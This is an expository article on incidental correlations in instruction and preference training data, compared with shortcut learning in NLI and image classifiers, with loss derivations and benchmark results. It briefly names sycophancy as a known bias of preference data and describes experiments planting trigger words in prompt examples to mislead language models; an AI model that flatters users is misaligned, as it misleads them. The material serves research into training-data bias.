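# Incidental correlations in instruction-tuning and preference data, compared with dataset bias in supervised learning

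## Instruction data, preference data and what makes a correlation incidental

An incidental correlation is a statistical link in training data that the makers of the data did not intend to teach. Developers turn a general language model into an assistant by training it further on instruction datasets, which pair requests with good answers, and preference datasets, which pair each request with a better and a worse answer. Both contain incidental correlations. For instance, the coding requests in one public collection use unusually formal words, and a model trained on that collection sometimes answers formally worded questions about language with code.

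Researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns to assign labels to inputs, encountered this problem earlier and called it dataset bias, annotation artefacts or shortcut learning. They found image classifiers that recognised cows by the grass around them, and text classifiers that relied on negation words to judge whether one sentence implied another. Much of their vocabulary also applies to assistants, but some does not, because the two kinds of training optimise different things.

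### Training on instructions

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text, so it may not answer a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. After instruction tuning, which is further training on examples that pair an instruction with a desired response, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

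Records in instruction datasets are simple. Dolly, an instruction dataset from Databricks, has 15,014 examples according to TensorFlow's catalogue, each with four text fields: an instruction, a context passage, a response and a category. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released all the training data for its assistant Tülu 3. One record in that data has the instruction "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" and a response that begins "James Watt did not invent the airplane".

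Training then goes on much as in pretraining, except that only the response counts. Write $x_i$ for the prompt of record $i$, $y_i$ for its response, $y_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th token of that response and $|y_i|$ for its length in tokens. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average cross-entropy over response tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{|y_i|} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,j} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,j-1}\right)$$

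Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a token. A token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The model uses the prompt as context but is not trained to predict it.

Every response token has the same weight in that sum. In the James Watt record, the lesson is presumably in the word "not", but the full sentence, the repetition of the inventor's name and the flat tone are also part of the target.

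Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, suspected that full weight on response tokens makes models overfit to common response patterns. They trained 525 models, covering five base models, three datasets and 35 ways of weighting prompt tokens against response tokens. The standard weighting never gave the best average over their five benchmarks, and the best weighting beat it by about 6.5% on average. But the best of 35 settings, picked on the same benchmarks, would usually beat any one default, so this gain is weaker support than it looks, and the link to response patterns remains their hypothesis.

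### Training on preferences

A preference dataset pairs each prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert builds a pair by asking one model twice for a short poem about a goldfish, requiring only the first time that each sentence start with the letter g. The stored prompt includes this requirement. The chosen poem, which meets it throughout, opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", while the rejected one opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides".

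The initial letters are the core feature of this pair, the property that makes the chosen response the right one. The chosen poem is also shorter, at 39 words against 50, but brevity is an incidental feature because it accompanies the choice without being the reason for it. We cannot tell from one pair which feature explains the choice, and we can tell from a thousand pairs only if the shorter poem is sometimes rejected.

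To learn from such pairs, developers commonly train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons turns two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

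$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)$$

The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If a score is a sum of contributions from separate features, whatever the responses share cancels out, and training learns only from the features that differ. Real reward models are not simple sums, so the cancelling is approximate. Instruction tuning doesn't subtract one response's score from another's, so shared features don't cancel out there.

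A second round of training then pushes the assistant towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives to a whole response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. For any scoring function $r$, the model that best trades score against drift satisfies

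$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

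Each DPO training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In principle, incidental features affect DPO much as they affect reward modelling. If shorter poems are preferred more often in the data, a reward model can learn to reward brevity, and DPO can teach the assistant brevity directly.

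### Correlations belong to data, shortcuts to models

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines a dataset artefact in a way that makes "incidental" precise, at least in theory. The definition uses a yes-or-no feature $f$ of an input $x$, the distribution $D$ of the training examples, and an ideal distribution $D^*$ that represents the task itself. The feature is an artefact if $f(x)$ correlates with the label in $D$ but not in $D^*$. Such a correlation comes from how people collected, wrote or filtered the examples, and ideal sampling would have removed it.

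That definition does not depend on a model, so finding out whether a trained model relies on the link takes a separate experiment. Some IMDB film reviews contain a score, such as 8/10, that reveals whether the review is favourable. Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered the scores in 100 such test reviews. Deleting the score changed a trained classifier's prediction for 9% of the reviews, and replacing it with ten minus the score changed the prediction for 34%. The classifier therefore relied on the scores to some extent, though for most reviews the rest of the text was enough to keep the prediction the same.

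A shortcut is the rule that a model has learned from such a link. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a picture, and moons in the other two corners. A simple fully connected network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures arranged the same way but could only guess when the shapes moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not by design have learned this shortcut, even from the same pictures with the same correlation.

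Counting features in a dataset can show that a model could learn a shortcut, but only tests on a trained model can show that it did. Much of the confusion in writing on this subject comes from conflating these two findings.

Unintended generalisation is a wider term for any behaviour on new inputs that results from the training data and that the developers did not want, whether or not it follows a simple rule. For example, Tülu 3's data contain about 250 records like the James Watt one, all correcting false claims about inventions. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the finished model, asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, denied that he had invented it.

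### Why "ideal" is contestable

Even for labelled data, researchers have to choose what the ideal distribution is. A perfectly fair sample of film reviews would still contain scores that match the verdicts. Those scores count as an artefact only if the task is to infer sentiment from prose that does not state it outright, an assumption Pezeshkpour and colleagues make in a footnote. Similarly, cows stand on grass most of the time, so even careful data collection would link the two, although grass is incidental to recognising cows. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations about it.

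As a stand-in for ideal sampling, Pezeshkpour and colleagues imagine well-trained annotators with all the relevant expertise, labelling examples drawn from the inputs that the model will receive. This is usually good enough for labels, since such annotators would mostly agree on, for example, whether a review is favourable.

If the same experts were asked to write the ideal answer to "How can I improve my sleep quality?", they would produce a dozen good answers, some a sentence long and some with headings. Style cannot simply be treated as incidental. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and contrasts a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation; many developers would want to teach the warmth. Length is even harder to classify. A longer answer is often more complete, so some correlation between length and quality would probably survive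 ideal sampling, and the dispute is about how much of the observed correlation is too much. The label "chosen" means only that a response was better than the one alternative, and both responses in a pair can be wrong.

Murray and colleagues argue that incidental correlations in assistant training data differ from classical shortcut learning because the data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely specify the full range of cases in which it should. The 250 invention records, for example, show the model correcting false premises but include no true premises, so they don't show when the model should not make a correction.

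In practice, calling a correlation in this kind of data incidental is a claim about what the people who made the data intended. That claim is uncontroversial for Franklin's lightning rod, but two competent teams could disagree about length, warmth or readiness to refuse in the same dataset.

### Three forms of the problem

In a prompt–response correlation, a feature of the prompt co-occurs with a feature of the response. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Someone who asks the model to elucidate a point of language may therefore get code back. Neither the word nor the code is a label. Code is the right response to a coding request, and formal wording is a reasonable way to make one, so an editor checking the records one at a time would find nothing to correct.

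The exception is an instruction that asks only for a label, which makes the task ordinary classification. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every review mentioning "ambiance" was positive and every other review was negative.

In a response–choice correlation, a feature of the response correlates with being chosen. If people comparing two answers about sleep repeatedly pick the longer one with headings, the reward model learns to score length and headings. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases of preference data, along with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency for the opening words of a response to decide the comparison. Of the three forms, only this one closely resembles the feature–label correlation of classification, because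 the pair is the input and the choice is the label. Rafailov and colleagues present reward modelling as binary classification. An auditor can count how often the longer response is chosen and compare that rate with one half, but it is unsettled what rate a good dataset should show.

The remaining form is a constant property, which every response in the dataset shares. Suppose a company trains an assistant on a thousand replies to billing complaints, all written by one employee who apologises every time. The training data do not determine whether the assistant will also apologise when asked for a pasta recipe, because they contain no reply without an apology and no request about anything but bills. Strictly speaking, the apology correlates with nothing inside the dataset because it never varies, and it is noticeable only in comparison with other text.

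Classification has no close counterpart to a property that every response shares. If every photograph in a training set shows daylight, daylight cannot help a classifier tell cats from dogs, though the classifier may do badly on photographs taken at night. In instruction tuning, the constant property is part of the output, so the loss falls as the model makes apologies more likely, whether it learns to apologize only when the subject is billing or regardless of the subject. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) distinguishes learning which responses suit a given instruction, $p(y \mid x)$, from learning what desirable responses look like in general, $p(y)$, which includes learning to apologize when every training reply does.

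*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a causal account in which curating a dataset fixes both the task in the examples and the persona of whoever answers. Training treats the dataset as a single signal, so the model cannot learn one without the other. On this account, the model shifts towards the persona on every prompt, including prompts on topics the dataset doesn't cover. Preference training gives some protection, because a feature that appears in both responses of a pair, such as an apology, roughly cancels out.

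Whether a property is constant also depends on which records are counted as the dataset. Developers assemble training data from batches, and a property that is constant within one batch becomes a prompt–response correlation once that batch joins the rest. For example, Tülu 3's mixture of about 940,000 records includes some 220 that teach the model who made it. The answer is always Ai2 within that batch, but in the whole mixture it is correlated with questions about the maker of an AI model. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models.

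## Tests on labelled datasets in supervised learning

Between 2011 and 2019, researchers working on classifiers developed most of the tests for incidental correlations that are still in use. Some hid part of the input and checked whether a classifier could still guess the label. Others wrote test examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or tested a trained model on another dataset for the same task. The work on images came first, but the tests are easier to follow on text, where most of them used the same task.

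### Hiding part of the input

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers used photo captions as premises and asked crowd workers to write one hypothesis of each type. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that the woman is selling the sticks to support her family, and the contradiction is that she isn't taking money for them. MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs, applied the same method to more varied text, including fiction and telephone conversations.

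The label describes how two sentences relate, so one sentence alone should reveal little about it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, checked this by training a simple classifier, fastText, on hypotheses without their premises. It sees only which words and two-word phrases a text contains. Researchers call a classifier that gets only part of each example a partial-input baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test with a neural network on ten datasets, including these two. Someone who always gave the most common label would be right about a third of the time, and both classifiers did much better (accuracy in %):

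| Dataset | Most common label | fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues took each word $w$ and computed how often the hypotheses that contain it have a given label $l$:

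$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

An uninformative word scores about one third for every label. In SNLI, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction over 52 occurrences, and "sleeping" scored 0.88 over 108. "Tall" scored 0.93 for neutral and "instrument" 0.90 for entailment. A later analysis, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), found that the phrase "nobody is" likewise occurs only in contradictions. These habits make sense, because a worker can contradict almost any caption about an activity by writing that everyone is asleep. Length also predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and that a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the 67% comes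 from many small cues.

A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test this by splitting the test examples into those fastText had classified correctly (easy) and those it had not (hard). The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, although the hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts. A model with only fastText's cues would have got nearly all the hard examples wrong, so the best model must have used the premise as well.

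High scores don't always come from artefacts. Poliak and colleagues' network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of them, SPR, it reached 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. SPR's hypotheses include claims about whether a participant in an event was sentient. Many of them can be answered without a premise by using knowledge about the world, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

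Success on partial inputs is harder to interpret with stronger models, because they can do more with less input. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on multiple-choice questions with only the options shown. Some successes were shallow. One model picked the only option that was not a kitchen item, and it failed once the correct answer was a kitchen item too. In other cases the models recalled facts or eliminated options, as a person might reasonably do.

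Low scores also need careful interpretation. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports a hypothesis-only check on two language models of 27 billion parameters. Their F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) were 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper takes this as evidence that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But unlike fastText, these models had not first been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled hypotheses, so they could pick up only the cues they already associated with a label. A model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would also score low, at about 17% if the labels are balanced and F1 is averaged over them.

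Replacing the crowd workers with a language model did not remove the cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines NLI hypotheses written by GPT-4 and other models. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained on the human-written SNLI data scored 72% on SNLI's own test examples and 88% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same cues as the crowd workers', only more consistently.

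### Reversing a suspected rule

To test whether a model uses a shortcut, researchers need a challenge set, which is a collection of examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built one called HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* because they suspected that NLI models judge entailment by word overlap.

The suspected rule is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. It gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows, but the rule still gives "entailment" because the words are the same.

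Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage this rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could handle these pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation and still follow the original rule elsewhere.

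HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The word-overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under the subsequence version, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent version, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

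McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The best, BERT, scored 84% on the ordinary test set. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the pairs right where the rule works. Where the rule fails, it got 16% right for word overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, and the other three models scored between 1% and 11%. BERT's average over all of HANS is about 55%, which is close to what guessing would give, but a model that guessed would score about the same on both halves.

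BERT probably did poorly on HANS because MultiNLI hadn't taught it to distinguish the entailed pairs from the others, not because the test is too difficult. A group of 95 crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with nearly the same accuracy on the entailed pairs (75%) as on the others (77%), and three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. BERT was also able to learn the distinction, since it scored close to 100% after further training on pairs built like those in HANS.

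HANS is therefore good evidence that these models used a shortcut. A partial-input baseline cannot provide such evidence, and it would not have found this shortcut, because word overlap can't be measured without the premise. But McCoy and colleagues had to suspect word overlap before they could write the templates. A model that predicts contradiction whenever it sees "nobody" could still pass HANS, because none of the templates tests for that.

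### Moving to another dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, began with a game they called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular image collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy kept rising with more training images. Most people in their labs scored more than 75% on a version of the game that showed three typical images from each collection.

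Some of this is unsurprising because the collections had different purposes, so one had more city streets and another more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the experiment using only cars, cropped from the images of five collections. Accuracy in identifying the source collection was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

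They also trained a classifier to recognise cars on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above those without, averaged 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not. Differences in difficulty between collections can distort this comparison. For example, classifiers trained to recognise people on PASCAL VOC or ImageNet scored higher on the other collections than on their own. Comparing classifiers on the same test images is safer. On ImageNet's car images, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, while those trained on the other five collections averaged 29.4%.

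A drop of this size shows that the classifier learned something specific to the dataset it was trained on, but doesn't identify what it learned. Torralba and Efros list several candidates, including the choice of images, photographers' habits and annotators' disagreements over labels such as "grass" and "lawn". The classifier may also have learned the surroundings instead of the object. McCoy and colleagues recount the case of a network that was good at recognising monkeys in their usual settings but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training images, guitars tended to appear with people and not with monkeys.

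Image collections have since become far larger and more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated Name That Dataset with three collections of between 12 million and a billion images, all meant for general pretraining. A modern network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Even a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He divided a single collection at random into pretend datasets. The network could only memorise which images belonged to each one, and the task soon became intractable as they added more images. The networks had evidently found differences between the three collections. Those differences may be harmless, since a model could learn to recognise cars from either of two collections that are easy to tell apart.

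### The same tests on prompted language models

The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS had learned NLI from hundreds of thousands of examples in one dataset. Language models can do such tasks with few or no examples, so there was reason to hope they would not pick up a dataset's peculiarities.

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested this on RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters. They turned each NLI pair into a text with a blank for the model to fill, and trained the model on 16 examples per label from MultiNLI. On HANS, it got 98.7% right where the overlap rules work and 7.4% where they fail. When the same number of training examples came from SNLI, the results were 91.3% and 31.7%.

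By McCoy and colleagues' counts, about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, so a random training sample of 48 pairs would usually contain none. The model may have generalised from pairs with partial overlap, but it seems more likely that it learned much of the rule in pretraining and used the examples mainly to identify the task.

Results on COPA, a dataset where the model has to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, are consistent with this. Kavumba and colleagues separated cues in the answer options alone from cues that link the options to the question. With eight training examples, RoBERTa scored 79.1% when the options alone gave the answer away and 77.4% when they did not. With 100 examples, the gap was still modest, at 84.6% and 80.0%. For cues that link the options to the question, the gap was already wide with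 eight examples, at 83.0% and 55.7%. A small sample therefore seemed to protect the model from peculiarities it would have had to learn from the dataset.

Kavumba and colleagues report that RoBERTa reached 90.1% on MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone. This figure is hard to accept, because the two studies from 2018 got 54% to 56%, and BERT got 84% with both sentences. Their split of MultiNLI into examples with and without cues in the hypothesis depends on this figure, so it is best to set the results for that split aside.

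Language models can also pick up a correlation from examples in the prompt, without being trained on them. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four solved examples of sentiment classification and added a trigger, such as the word "movie", to the end of those with one label. They also added the trigger to test reviews with the opposite label. GPT2-large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, below the 50% it would get by guessing. Adding the triggers to the solved examples alone changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

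Tang and colleagues report that larger models are more susceptible to triggers, but their results only partly support this. On one dataset, the word trigger lowered the score of OPT-13B by 21 points and OPT-1.3B by 6, but OPT-2.7B by less than 1. On another, a trigger sentence lowered OPT-2.7B's score much more than OPT-13B's. The smallest model, GPT2-base, was already scoring at about chance level without a trigger, so its small losses don't show that it is robust.

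For larger assistants, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, put together a set of tests called Shortcut Suite, which includes 9,000 pairs from HANS. Some prompts contained no solved examples and others contained three from MultiNLI. The last three columns below give accuracy (in %) on the HANS pairs where the rule fails:

| Model and prompt | MultiNLI | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
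|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 83.9 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no examples | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, three examples | 61.7 | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 57.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, three examples | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

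GPT-4 largely no longer used the plain overlap rule, though it still made mistakes on the narrower versions. The weaker models did far worse when the prompt contained three ordinary examples from MultiNLI, which again suggests that a few examples can make a model use a rule it already has.

The last row shows why HANS scores are hard to interpret without MultiNLI scores. ChatGLM3-6B got every HANS pair right where the overlap rule gives the correct answer and every pair wrong where it doesn't, as a model following the rule would. But its score on ordinary MultiNLI pairs was close to the one third that a constant answer would get, so it was probably answering "entailment" to nearly everything, regardless of overlap. BERT's 84% on MultiNLI rules out this explanation for the original HANS result.

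Shortcut Suite also tests for the negation cue. Yuan and colleagues appended true but irrelevant statements, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. This leaves the correct label unchanged, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The word "not" may not account for the whole fall, because GPT-4's accuracy also dropped to 67.4% when they added phrases without negation, like "red is red". Odd text therefore seems to lower accuracy by itself. Asking the models to reason step by step helped in many cases. With three examples, it raised LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on word overlap from 3.6% to 66.2%. But without examples, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on subsequences from 73.5% to 61.3%.

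All of these assistants date from 2023 or earlier, and it is an open question whether the frontier models of 2026 still fail HANS in the same way. GPT-4's results on plain overlap suggest that they would do better on at least that part. HANS is still used on smaller models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used it to look for overlap rules in a version of Llama-2-7B trained on MultiNLI.

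### What the tests need from the data

A hypothesis-only score of 67% is striking because NLI has three fixed labels, and always guessing the most common one would score only 34%. Instruction data has no fixed set of labels. Each output is a whole text, so there is no chance rate for writing a good answer about sleep. An auditor can define a label, such as whether the response contains code, and train a classifier to predict it from part of the prompt. This could reveal unsuspected cues in prompts, but only for the response features the auditor chose to examine.

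The test also needs an input whose parts can be separated. In NLI, an auditor can remove the premise and keep the hypothesis intact. In a prompt that asks a model to "elucidate" a point of grammar, the formal verb also states the request, so the auditor cannot remove the style and keep the task. The auditor can reword the prompt, but must first suspect that the word matters, as with a challenge set.

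Preference data is closer to the older supervised setting, since random guessing picks the chosen response 50% of the time and the prompt is easy to hide. But a high score is hard to interpret. A classifier that picks the chosen response without the prompt may have learned to pick longer responses, or it may have detected many mistakes in the other response. The sentient experts in SPR raised the same difficulty.

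Challenge sets depend on a known right answer. HANS works because people agree on whether a sentence implies that the actor paid the judge. Some requests to an assistant also have a right answer. For example, Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, so a model that denies it is wrong. But people often disagree about how warm or long a response should be, so a test that reverses one of these cues cannot determine which response should be preferred.

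Name That Dataset requires the least information of these tests, only a record of where each example came from, which developers usually have when they assemble instruction data from batches. If a classifier can tell from a prompt which batch it belongs to, the prompt also contains enough information for an assistant to reproduce that batch's style of response. However, the classifier would probably succeed on most mixtures simply because the batches cover different subjects, such as coding and recipes. A better version would follow the cropped-car test and compare prompts on the same subject from different batches.

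## Why a learner uses incidental features

MultiNLI contained 261 pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, so BERT could in principle have learned from them that the rule fails. Some explanations of why it did not are based on how networks learn, and others on the statistics of the data. For preference data, a 2026 theorem appears to show that DPO puts weight on incidental features for almost any data. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but it leaves out one important case.

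### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to fit easy features first and keep relying on them, even if a more complicated feature would work better on new data. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Which features are easy depends on the network, as the two networks trained on stars and moons showed.

The loss function partly explains why a learner uses incidental features. Two-label classifiers, reward models and DPO all minimise $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. Each example changes the model's weights in proportion to $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. Suppose an easy incidental feature is enough to bring most examples to a margin of 4. Those examples then change every weight, including the core feature's, only about one twenty-eighth as much as they would at a margin of 0, because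 little error is left to correct. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, attribute this effect, known as gradient starvation, to gradient descent fitting easier features early. Only the examples on which the easy feature gives the wrong answer still produce large updates, and MultiNLI had few of those.

Instruction tuning applies a similar loss to every response token. If the word "elucidate" and the subject of a request both predict code in the response, then once the model has learned to use one of them, learning the other reduces the loss by less.

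In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give another reason, which is that a dataset covers few of the possible inputs. They borrow the idea of sensitivity, the number of single-feature changes to an input that would alter the right answer. Language has high sensitivity, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. But a dataset rarely contains both versions. With only 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, and in a random sample of 10,000, most examples have no neighbour that differs in a single feature. A rule with low sensitivity can therefore fit the data perfectly, and a learner with a bias towards simple rules will tend to find it. Gardner and colleagues argue this but did not test it experimentally.

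### Competency problems and the z-statistic

Which of the easy features are incidental depends on the choice of ideal distribution, not on simplicity bias. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if, under its ideal distribution, no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. They treat words as the features and argue that all language-understanding tasks are competency problems, and therefore that any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

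The word "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or follow a negation, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

To show how such correlations arise, they imagine a person who draws examples from the ideal distribution and discards some of them. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the person rejects the review with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the reviews that remain, the share of those with "amazing" that are positive is

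$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

Without rejection the share is one half, and with $r = 0.5$ it is two thirds. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the deviation easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to one half.

Their test for a deviation is the standard one for a proportion. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences have a given label, and the expected share is $p_0$, then

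$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

A word might occur 400 times in SNLI, with 45% of those occurrences in contradictions. SNLI has three labels, so $p_0$ is one third. The numerator is 0.117 and the denominator is 0.0236, so $z$ is about 4.95. That would be very strong evidence of a correlation if only one word were tested. But Gardner and colleagues corrected for testing 28,000 words, which raises the threshold to about 4.96, so this word would just miss it.

 

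The statistic combines the size of a deviation with the number of times a word occurs. "Nobody", which occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, gets a $z$ of about 10. A word that appears with one label 36% of the time, barely above one third, gets a $z$ of 8 if it occurs 20,000 times. A high score therefore means that a deviation is real, but the deviation can still be tiny. In SNLI, the words with the highest scores for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which a search for extreme cues would have missed.

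Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models respond to such words. For each label, they gave a model trained on SNLI the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, one word at a time. Compared with the low-scoring words, the high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures may not reflect how the models treat the same words in a sentence.

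### Objections to the premise

The premise that every single-word correlation is spurious is hard to defend for a classifier meant for practical use. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful evidence for classifying real film reviews accurately. They call it a red herring only when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their data also contain an exception. In a test of whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, "have" followed by "of" almost always goes with the noun. They note that this is not an artefact, because English grammar nearly determines the answer.

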